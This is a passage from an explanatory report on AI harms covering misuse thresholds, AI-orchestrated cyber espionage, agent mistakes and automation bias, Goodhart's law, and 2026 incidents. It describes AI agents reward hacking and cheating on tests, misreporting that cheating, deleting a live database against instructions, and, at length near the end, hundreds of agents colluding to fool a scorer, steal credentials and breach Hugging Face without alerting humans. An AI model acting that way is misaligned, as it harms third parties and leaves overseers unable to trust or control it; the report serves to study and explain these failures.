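Developers now apply stronger precautions than the trial alone would suggest. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known weapons. CB-2 concerns new weapons, which take rare expertise to develop. In the system card summaries on its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) reports that it treats Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, as having CB-1 capabilities, and that the model does not reach CB-2. The company reached the same conclusions about Claude Haiku 5.5, a much smaller model, using only automated tests.

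In June, Anthropic judged in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that the models had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The same month, OpenAI reported that its specialised biology model, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, met its "High" threshold for biological and chemical capability but fell short of "Critical".

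None of this contradicts Hong and colleagues, who tested older models and counted the people who finished the work. Developers use threshold findings to decide which safeguards to apply, and they have good reason to apply them before anyone has demonstrated the harm. But a threshold finding is weaker evidence of how much a model helps, because the company is judging its own product, partly with the kind of test that the trial suggests may overstate practical help. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to be public.

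### Espionage with an AI workforce

Hacking needs no laboratory, so a language model can do much more of the work itself. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) described an operation that the company detected in mid-September and attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, the attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They got past Claude's safeguards by posing as a security firm testing defences, and Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation.

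That percentage measures how much of the labour the AI did, not how much it increased the attackers' capabilities (its uplift). A state-sponsored group could presumably have attacked many of the same targets without AI, given more staff or more time.

Uplift is probably greater for people who started with less. By September 2026, Anthropic had reported that the same way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. An activist using stolen access keys and several individual criminals had each kept up campaigns that would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. In a separate study of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse, Anthropic found that high-risk attackers now differed from low-risk ones in how they coordinated the work rather than in technical skill.

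Outsiders cannot easily check these claims. The National (2026) quoted a social media user who complained that the media repeat Anthropic's unverifiable statements without asking meaningful questions. The complaint has some merit, because Anthropic selected the cases, says they are not typical, and holds the records. Outside reports give the claims some support. Microsoft had already published a report on one of the theft methods that Anthropic attributed to Russian spies, and in 2023 the journalism network Forbidden Stories described a surveillance product much like one in Anthropic's report. These reports make it more credible that the operations happened, but they don't show how much worse Claude made them.

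### Fraud and synthetic media

Fraud makes up a growing share of reported AI incidents, though these reports have the problems already described. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a North Korean scheme to obtain jobs by deception and a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The following year's report adds a network of fake dating apps built to defraud their users. These cases establish that criminals use AI, but they don't show how much money was lost in total or how much the same people would have stolen without it.

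Measuring success per attempt can also understate the harm from fraud. If AI lets a swindler write to 10,000 people instead of 100, he can take far more money even if each message is no more convincing than before. Anthropic accounts for this by defining uplift as how much more harm was done with AI than without it, and by considering speed and scale as well as depth.

Synthetic sexual images harm victims much more directly, with no need for a laboratory or bank transfer. A model cannot detect whether the person depicted has consented, so a developer who wants to prevent abuse has to block such images altogether, and many do. Narayanan and Kapoor treat sexual images of children differently because the content is harmful however it is used.

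Political deception may not need false content. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on vaccine hesitancy in which true but misleading material on social media had about 50 times the effect of false material. A propagandist could ask a perfectly truthful model for an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading context himself.

### Does wider access mean more catastrophe?

The gravest argument about misuse has five premises:

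1. Some people want to cause death or destruction on a huge scale.
2. Most of them fail, or never try, because they lack skill, helpers or equipment.
3. Capable AI supplies part of what they lack.
4. As access spreads, some of them will obtain a capable model without effective safeguards.
5. Defences will not improve fast enough to make up for this.

If all five hold, wider access should lead to more catastrophes, though the effect may not be visible in any single case. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people attempted an attack each year and that AI raised each one's chance of success from one in 100,000 to one in 20,000. That increase of 0.004 percentage points would be far too small for a trial of 153 people to detect, but it would cut the expected time between successful attacks from 100 years to 20.

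The first premise is hard to dispute, although nobody knows how many such people there are. The second and third fit hacking better than biology. A hacker mostly lacks expertise and labour, which AI can supply, but a would-be bioterrorist also lacks materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill. In the trial, more than nine in ten people failed to finish the core sequence even though they were given a laboratory.

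Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept the fourth premise. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they estimate that publicly available models, including open-weight models that anyone can download and run, trail the most capable ones by a few months at most. This gives them reason to doubt that restricting access can work for long. Controls on nuclear weapons could rely on the scarcity of enriched uranium, but AI has no equivalent.

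They therefore put most of the defence downstream, where an attacker has to use the model's output. Email scanners can catch phishing whether a person or a model wrote it. Companies that make DNA to order can screen customers' requests, and governments can track dangerous materials. These measures also work against attackers who don't use AI. In computer security, anyone has for years been able to download automated tools that find flaws at a scale no human could match. Defenders adopted these tools too, and had the advantage of better access to their own systems.

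The espionage campaign supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point about context, since a request to test a company's defences looks much the same whether it comes from a security firm or a spy. Anthropic did eventually detect the campaign, which is consistent with their view that it is far easier to spot misuse by looking back over an account's many requests than to build safety into the model. A company can review requests this way only for models it hosts itself.

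Their position is weakest on the fifth premise. They concede that attackers aren't held back by the slow pace at which organisations adopt new technology, that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, and that the American government has underinvested in resilience. Attackers can also automate their response to downstream defences. The Russian operation in Anthropic's 2026 report used AI agents to test its malicious software against security products and rebuild it until they no longer recognised it. Anthropic concluded that AI had shifted the burden back onto defenders. It also claimed that capable attackers can now outpace detection, "at least in theory".

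Relying on downstream defences is harder in biology, because people who have already been infected can't be patched the way software can after an attack. Even a few months' delay in access may be worthwhile if somebody uses the time to improve screening and other defences. Developers can also restrict access without withholding a model entirely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a single model released in two forms, with extra safeguards on the general version that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Such blocks also stop some legitimate research, as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted when they wrote that the only way to ensure a model never helps a bioterrorist is to make it refuse all bioengineering.

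## Mistakes and over-reliance: when a system simply gets it wrong

Refusals and access controls give no protection when an honest user makes an ordinary request and the system gets it wrong. Shah and colleagues use "mistake" to mean a case where the system does not know that its action will cause harm. In their example, an AI agent running a power grid has no information that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line, burns it out and causes a power cut.

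A useful test of whether a harm was a mistake is whether a more competent or better-informed system with the same goal would have avoided it. A grid agent with the maintenance records, for example, would have sent the power another way. In reward hacking, by contrast, a system gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. Greater competence does not fix this and may make it worse.

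Real cases are harder to classify as mistakes or misalignment. In July 2025 a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. The user had repeatedly told it to make no changes. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) note in *The Agent Incident Registry* that the agent issued several consequential commands without anyone approving each one. A more competent agent would surely have left the database alone, which suggests a mistake. But the instruction was in the agent's input, so the agent "knew" about it in DeepMind's very broad sense, and the case might count as misalignment.

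Repeating a task can help show whether a system made a mistake or has the wrong goal, because a system with the wrong goal should tend to fail in the same direction each time. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) usually ran models at least 30 times on each question and split the models' errors into bias, the tendency to give the same wrong result, and variance, the scatter between attempts. On science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, the share of error due to variance grew as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Hägele and colleagues therefore expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

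The experiments used models from 2025. They don't show that consistent errors come from bad goals, since a model that has learned a false fact will also repeat it very consistently. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

### Unfamiliar conditions

A model learns patterns from its training examples. If conditions later differ from those examples, those patterns may no longer apply, but the model still produces an output, which usually looks like any other. Harm follows when somebody acts on that output without checking it.

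In 2025 a weapons-detection system at a Baltimore-area high school flagged a student's bag of crisps as a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, call the error ordinary. They attribute its severity to the school's procedure, which did not require a person to confirm the alert before armed officers responded.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on general research tasks and simulated airline customer service. They made tools fail at random, altered the format of the data, and reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. Most models coped well with the failures and the new formats, but many still did worse when the instructions were reworded. A customer who writes "end my plan" may therefore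 get a different result from one who writes "cancel my subscription".

This would matter less if a model could recognise when it was likely to be wrong and ask for help. Newer models state confidence levels that match their overall success rate better than older models' did, but on the research tasks they had not become noticeably better at separating their right answers from their wrong ones. A model that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help the user decide which answers to check.

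### How errors build up

The longer a task is, the more chances there are for small errors. Suppose each step succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happened before, and any error ruins the whole task. The chance of completing *t* steps is then *pᵗ*. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a 100-step task succeeds about 37% of the time. Raising the per-step rate to 99.9% increases the task's success rate to about 90%.

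By the same formula, the longest task that a system can complete half the time is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 steps at 99.9%. That improvement of 0.9 percentage points looks trivial on a test of short tasks, but it allows tasks ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) stresses this optimistic side of the arithmetic.

In practice, a model's earlier errors make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list that paired common words with numbers, then named one word at a time and asked for a running total. All but the smallest models did the first step almost perfectly, but by turn 15, even the best model in this experiment had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. The researchers then planted false answers in the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more new errors the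 models made. A plausible explanation is that training teaches a model to continue text in keeping with what came before, and mistakes in a text are usually followed by more mistakes.

Larger models had the same problem, but "thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did not. One version of GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. These results are now a year old.

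The simple formula is too pessimistic because agents can correct their own mistakes. A coding agent, for example, can run a test, read the error message and fix its code. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) that newer agents adapted to mistakes much better than older ones, which tended to repeat the action that had failed. The newer agents still struggled when they got no clear feedback. Other errors take effect before anyone can correct them. Rabanser and colleagues cite an incident in which OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

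Researchers still disagree about whether an AI agent's risk of failure rises or falls during a task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the risk is the same for each minute the task would take a human. If so, the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. METR had found that they were between a sixth and a quarter as long. Ord has since concluded that the risk probably falls as a task goes on.

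Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, objects that this pattern could arise even if the risk within each task never changed. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 50% risk of failure in every hour and the other half carry a 1% risk. About 75% of one-hour tasks would succeed, and about 62% of two-hour tasks. The second hour would seem safer than the first, but only because half of the hard tasks had already failed, leaving mostly easy ones. Zhao's analysis of repeated runs tentatively suggests that risk rises during a task, but it depends on assumptions that cannot be tested with the available data.

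### When people stop checking

A person who reviews each result can catch many of these errors. But if a system is usually right, most checks find nothing and begin to feel like a waste of time, so people check less and the next error gets through. Researchers call excessive trust in automated output "automation bias". *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss something the system did not flag. A doctor might treat a disease that the software wrongly reported, or overlook a tumour because the software gave no warning.

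The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did a labelling task with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work, and when they viewed AI more favourably.

*What's the Difference?* (2026) reviews evidence that wrong advice from language models can sway even medically trained people who understand AI. In one study of pathologists, an AI estimate that matched a pathologist's own wrong estimate reinforced the error.

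Laboratory studies may exaggerate the problem for people doing their own jobs, though. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had little reason to care about questions such as whether a stranger would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias used experts on realistic tasks, and similar studies among the nine found much weaker effects. These results are encouraging, but they come from short studies and may not apply to an expert who has approved a thousand correct outputs in a row.

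People rely less on a system if they have to decide for themselves before they see its answer. Explanations reduce over-reliance when they make the answer easy to check, but otherwise they can increase it.

### Normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however careful people are. The parts of these systems interact in complex ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot easily see. The systems are also tightly coupled, which means that one event follows another so quickly that people have little chance to step in.

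According to Perrow, complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires strict procedures from the centre, and an organisation cannot fully have both. Extra safety devices may not help, since they add parts that can interact. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they result from how the system is built, even if they are rare. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to AI and points out that many accidents happen while every part works as intended.

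From the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to prove Perrow wrong. Aircraft carriers, air traffic control centres and some nuclear power stations ran dangerous, complicated operations with very few serious accidents. The researchers credited constant training, overlapping checks, open reporting of small errors and a habit of letting whoever knew most take charge in an emergency, whatever their rank. Critics replied that a good record may partly reflect luck. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons and found enough near misses to side largely with Perrow.

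Neither theory fits AI perfectly. The Replit deletion was tightly coupled, since the command took effect at once, but the interaction doesn't seem to have been complex. An agent had access to live data, and nobody had to approve its actions. A confirmation step might well have prevented the loss. Groups of agents look more like Perrow's systems. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) warns that very similar agents that trust one another may spread each other's errors. Still, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that anyone who applies Perrow to a particular AI system needs to show how its parts interact.

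A hospital or an airline using AI can apply the Berkeley researchers' lessons more easily than an AI developer can. Crews on an aircraft carrier practise for years with equipment they know well, whereas developers often replace a model within months, so users have to learn how the new one fails. Success can also encourage bad habits. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) borrows its title from a study of the 1986 *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. That study described how people come to accept a breach of safety rules after it repeatedly does no harm. A user who has let an agent run a hundred unreviewed commands without trouble can easily come to accept skipping the review in the same way.

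### What incident records show

Public records confirm that AI systems do damage without any attacker, but they don't show how often. Kumar and colleagues' registry contains 487 records of events disclosed from 2022 to early September 2026. In 92 cases the failure involved no adversary, and 87 of those caused real harm. The failures include destructive commands and agents publishing material that nobody had told them to publish. Only 38 of the 92 involved generative AI that took the action itself. Most of the others involved physical machines controlled by different kinds of AI.

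Agents' harmless slips rarely become public, so the figure of 87 in 92 is not a reliable estimate of how often such failures cause harm. The registry's creators work for a company that sells security products for agents, which they disclose as a conflict of interest. Their comparison with InjecAgent, a security test, is still useful. Each of the test's 1,054 cases depends on an instruction planted by an attacker, so an agent could pass them all and still delete a database when no one had attacked it.

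Jiao and colleagues classified 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children by their main failure, defined as the one closest to the harm. They attributed 779 (59%) to how organisations deployed, governed or designed the product, 297 (22%) to misuse, 196 (15%) to the model's behaviour and 59 (4%) to the handling of private data. The largest group includes 146 cases of over-reliance or misleadingly human-like design.

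These figures suggest that a better model alone would not fix many of the reported problems, but the boundaries between categories are uncertain. The largest group also includes breaches of regulations, which are not mistakes by an AI system. Two people coding the same incidents agreed only moderately on the type of failure, so Jiao and colleagues treat these findings as provisional. They classified the school weapons detector case as a model failure, although a human check might have kept the police away.

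### Will better models solve the problem?

Shah and colleagues expect mistakes to be significantly less likely than misuse or misalignment to cause severe harm. They recommend more capable models, gradual release, keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes, and "shields" that verify an action is safe. They argue that testing and other ordinary engineering practices have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely and should work as well for AI. One weakness of this comparison is that thousands of copies of one model might make the same mistake at the same moment, which human operators rarely do.

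Results so far partly support the optimists. Rabanser and colleagues found that the newest models broke rules much less often than older ones, and that most violations were of low or moderate severity. But accuracy improved much faster than reliability over 24 months of releases, and agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. The study covered only two sets of tasks, with one software set-up for each, so other uses may show a different pattern.

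Even a large fall in errors may not reduce harm if people check less. Suppose a system is wrong 5% of the time and its user catches nine in ten errors, so 0.5% of results are uncaught errors. If a better system is wrong only 1% of the time, but its user has grown complacent and catches only four in ten errors, the share of uncaught errors rises slightly, to 0.6%.

Wider use can have a similar effect. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) separates harm per use from the amount of use. If harm per use fell by 90% while use grew twentyfold, total harm would double. The framework would label this trend "mitigating", because each use had become safer, and recommend continued monitoring in case the safeguards failed.

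Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents should be held to a higher standard of reliability as they become more autonomous. An agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but unacceptable if it acts alone. As agents improve, it becomes tempting to remove the reviewer. A company that does so should compare the errors that will take effect without a reviewer with the errors the reviewer used to miss.

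## Badly specified goals: when a system does what it was scored on

AI systems would still cause some harm even if they never made errors, because a system can succeed at something nobody wanted. A call centre that pays its staff for each call they finish will soon have staff who hang up on people with complicated problems, even though they know how to help.

Let *V* be the true value of a system's results for the people it should serve, and let *P* be the proxy objective the system is scored on. Developers choose *P* because it usually rises and falls with *V*, but training optimizes the system only for *P*.

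### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. This idea, now called Goodhart's law, is best known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law covers at least two effects, one much worse than the other.

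The milder effect is purely statistical. Suppose that *P* equals *V* plus a random error. Someone who picks the highest-scoring option out of many will tend to pick one whose error raised its score. If the value and the error are independent and both follow a bell curve centred on zero, an option that scores *p* has an expected true value of *p* × *a*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* is the variance of the value and *b* is the variance of the error. When the two variances are equal, the expected true value is half the score. A higher score still means a better result on average.

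The worse effect occurs when a system can raise its score by damaging what the score is meant to measure. For example, a help desk might score an AI system on the number of tickets it closes. The system could solve six problems an hour, each worth +1 to the customers, or close 60 tickets an hour without solving anything, each worth −0.5 because the customer has wasted time and has to start again.

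| How the system spends an hour | Tickets closed (*P*) | True value (*V*) |
|---|---|---|
| Solving every ticket | 6 | +6 |
| 50 minutes solving, 10 minutes closing unsolved tickets | 15 | 0 |
| Closing every ticket unsolved | 60 | −30 |

If *s* is the share of each hour that the system spends closing unsolved tickets, the score is 6 + 54*s* and the true value is 6 − 36*s*. Increasing *s* therefore raises the score and makes customers worse off. When the system spends just ten minutes of each hour this way, the true value is zero, but the score is two and a half times that of a system that closes no unsolved tickets.

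None of this would show up early in training. A system that had tried only faster ways of solving problems might improve from four an hour to six. *P* and *V* would rise together, and the managers would reasonably conclude that they had chosen a good measure. The problem starts when the system tries closing a ticket unsolved and its score goes up. More training and greater capability both make that discovery more likely, which is why harder optimisation of *P* can lower *V*.

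The managers could subtract two points for each ticket that a customer reopens. If half of the customers with unsolved tickets reopened them, sixty false closures would score 60 − 60 = 0, and solving problems would again score higher. But if the system made reopening a ticket so tedious that only one customer in ten bothered, false closures would score 60 − 12 = 48. The penalty works only if the managers foresee every way the system could avoid it.

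Goodhart's law describes a tendency, and some measures stay reliable indefinitely when used as targets. For example, developers can optimize a chess program for winning as much as they like, because its users want it to win. The danger depends on whether an option exists that raises *P* while lowering *V*, whether the system can find it, and whether anyone will notice in time.

### A boat race and a health programme

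The standard example of reward hacking is an agent that OpenAI trained in 2016 to play the motorboat racing game *CoastRunners*. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the course. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players did on average. The behaviour did no harm, and anyone watching could see that something had gone wrong.

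A bad proxy is much harder to spot when the score looks sensible and the victims are scattered. American health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for programmes that give extra care to people with complex needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) found that the algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost and used that as a proxy for how much care they needed. Sicker patients generally cost more, but the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. The algorithm therefore rated their needs as lower.

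At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The algorithm did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Costs reflected unequal treatment, so forecasting them more accurately would not have helped, and the remedy was to predict something closer to health.

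The health algorithm predicted the wrong quantity, and people acted on its predictions. It did not exploit a loophole, as the boat did. Reward hacking also involves a search for high scores, so the gap between *P* and *V* can widen long after the developers have checked it.

### How often current models cheat

In programming, the usual proxy is a set of hidden tests. A developer takes an old version of a real program, asks a model to fix a known bug, and rewards the model if the tests pass. The tests pass whether the model worked out the fix or found it somewhere.

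Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave coding models 20 hard tasks from three large open-source projects, including Linux, and ran each model three times on every task. Later versions of the software contained the real fixes, but Gui had removed those versions and cut off the internet, so the models could not find them. Nearly every model searched for the fixes anyway. The models typically began by trying to solve the task themselves and started searching when they got stuck. They looked first for later changes in the project's history, then in stored data that engineers rarely touch, and finally across the rest of the computer. They rarely searched on easy problems.

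Gui argues that models learned this shortcut during training, in environments where the answer was accessible. This explanation is plausible, but Gui examined finished models rather than their training, so the study could not test it. The study also cannot show how often models cheat in general, because Gui chose tasks hard enough to provoke cheating.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured cheating rates on a larger scale. In its hacking tests, a model has to retrieve a "flag", a hidden string of characters, from a simulated computer system. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut that is outside the scope of the task or that the rules forbid. All five models in the analysis tried to cheat, although nobody had prompted them to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by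 Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rates at 14.1% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11.4% for GPT-5.5, compared with 9.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

These rates are probably underestimates, because AISI used another model to look for cheating and warns that that model may have missed some. Small differences in the ranking mean little. GPT-5.4's rate comes from 67 of 475 runs, so chance could move it by about three percentage points either way. The rates count attempts, and AISI says that to the best of its knowledge no model cheated successfully in the results it has published.

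More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often. AISI concludes that a developer's training methods matter a great deal, as well as its models' ability. This complicates the simple reading of Goodhart's law, in which a better optimiser always does more damage. Ability determines which loopholes a system can find and use, but evidently not how often it tries. Even if the rate of cheating stays the same, cheating could do more harm as models improve, because their methods may become more damaging and harder to detect.

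Some of this behaviour counts as cheating only because it happens in a test. An engineer fixing a fault in Linux would be foolish not to check whether somebody had already fixed it. Gui therefore treats routine browsing of a project's history as honest work, and OpenAI points out that people may want an intelligent agent to find shortcuts. Whether looking up the answer defeats the purpose depends on why somebody set the task, which a pass mark doesn't show. Searching the whole computer for hidden tests is harder to excuse.

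When AISI asked models about their conduct, the models did not reliably report their cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but this record is also incomplete. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the unauthorised action in 40% of cases. AISI also saw models consider whether an action would be cheating and then take it.

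Cheating can also make a test score unreliable. METR (2026) reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. The finding is perhaps more credible because OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR had been trying to measure the length of task, in human working time, that the model could complete with a 50% success rate. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating, and that METR considered no figure in that range reliable. A test score is a proxy for ability, and here the estimates of that ability differed by a factor of about 24. In its system card, quoted by R&D World, OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating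 research results".

### The Hugging Face attack of July 2026

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face combined all of these elements, this time with a real victim. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that also published it.

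The agents had been assigned to hack something else. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can attack software. Each agent received a target program with a known weakness and had to use that weakness to obtain a flag. Each agent was told to use only the specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests so that it could measure the models' full ability.

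Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. The benchmark's creators estimate that in 30 to 40% of the tasks, the specified weakness cannot be used to get the flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, some with budgets large enough to run for days.

The agents were not supposed to have any contact with each other, but on 8 July some of them began leaving messages in a system they shared. One agent had concluded that its task could not be solved because the program discarded the output of the faulty code, and it posted a short request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on what became the main message board. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Some agents became coordinators, and one gave out hundreds of assignments.

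Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without attacking the target. But they had concluded from a published paper about ExploitGym that the scorer would also check how each agent had obtained its flag and would reject one obtained in the wrong way. They spent days looking for a way to satisfy or fool that check, and this took up most of the work on the board. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented the check, so any of the agents could have received full marks by submitting the calculated flag.

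The agents targeted Hugging Face, which hosts data about AI tests, to look for records of earlier ExploitGym runs that might show how the scorer worked. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. The next morning the same agent found a way to extract private data from the company's servers. Hundreds of others then stopped their other work to join in, and by the afternoon agents were running their own code inside Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI, they downloaded four private code repositories and gained full control of at least one production machine.

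About 700 agents took part in the attack. Many of the other 500 probably never faced the choice, so they can't all be counted as refusals. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined.

METR found one agent that declined entirely. It wrote in its reasoning that another agent's activity was malicious and that it should stay away. A second agent discovered that it could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines and held back on ethical grounds, but it kept using stolen credentials. Another proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the board for objections. A different agent vetoed the email as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get past security, though both agents were using a computer that agents had broken into.

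No agent is known to have alerted a human, though a search of all the transcripts found between three and six that considered it. One reasoned that reporting exposed credentials was not its task.

Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment, and METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July.

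### What drove the agents

OpenAI attributes the attack to an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages that drew other agents away from their assigned goals. Its central explanation is reward hacking, and it has evidence from training that outsiders lack. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI reviewed the models' reasoning from past training and found that both this kind of cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had become more common over the training runs that led to the models in the attack.

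The company also blames persistence. The 898 tasks include 198 (22%) that no model has solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that could reason for longer were also more likely to end up on the board. Both findings fit the idea that persistence led agents to try forbidden methods after the permitted ones failed. They are not conclusive, though, because an agent that runs for longer also has more time to find the board by chance.

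METR agrees with OpenAI about the impossible tasks but differs somewhat on the motive. OpenAI's report says that the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions online. METR concludes that they mainly wanted to understand the scorer, and that many were already convinced their own task had no solution. It used AI to examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and 97 of them gave access to the scorer or information about it as a reason. But 89 also mentioned finding solutions or records of other attempts. METR classified the scorer as the primary motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. It says the two motives were often hard to separate, so its account is closer to OpenAI's than it first appears.

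The difference still matters for prevention. If the agents had only been looking for answers, hiding the answers better and setting solvable tasks might have stopped them. Agents that attack the scoring process will remain a problem in any task where they infer that success depends on a scorer.

Reward hacking also explains the cooperation less well than the cheating. Agents shared discoveries that brought them no benefit, and some volunteered for experiments that would almost certainly make them fail their own tasks. That is odd for a system that seeks only its own score. Many volunteers thought they had little to lose, because they had seen a flag that they believed would disqualify them. But others clearly wrote that they were acting to help their peers. OpenAI suspects that this grew out of training in which models learn to work together through an official tool. It found that agents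 had occasionally used improvised channels during training and had been rewarded for the results. If so, the models had learned a habit of helping one another that persisted even when it didn't improve their scores.

METR could not test these explanations of where the behaviour came from, because the agreed scope of its investigation excluded the models' training. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and received about 1,300 transcripts, which they believe cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main board. They could not run the experimental model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, but METR states that the company removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes it.

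The most awkward limitation is that most of the transcripts were far too long for people to read, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% or so of the attackers. It made errors that they took some time to notice, and it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. They saw no sign that it had lied, but they are not confident they would have caught it. The number of messages and the broad course of events seem well established, but the breakdown of motives is much less certain, and METR did not have time to check it in detail.

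OpenAI's description of the attack as an outlier also needs qualification. Nothing on this scale had happened before, but the company's own report describes agents leaving notes for one another and using an exposed Hugging Face credential in May. Its strongest reassurance comes from preliminary experiments in which the software and standing instructions from its public products cut the tendency to break into outside systems more than a hundredfold. OpenAI was testing its own models, but if the result holds up, a model that cheats readily in one setting may rarely do so in another, and much depends on the instructions it is given.

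### Other unauthorised actions in 2026

Other organisations found similar behaviour in the same months. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency (2026), *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

AISI had two cases of its own. In one, someone had accidentally made a hacking test unsolvable, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's systems, but failed. The more serious case came to light on 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models and deliberately open internet access. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both with their usual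 filters against hacking switched off.

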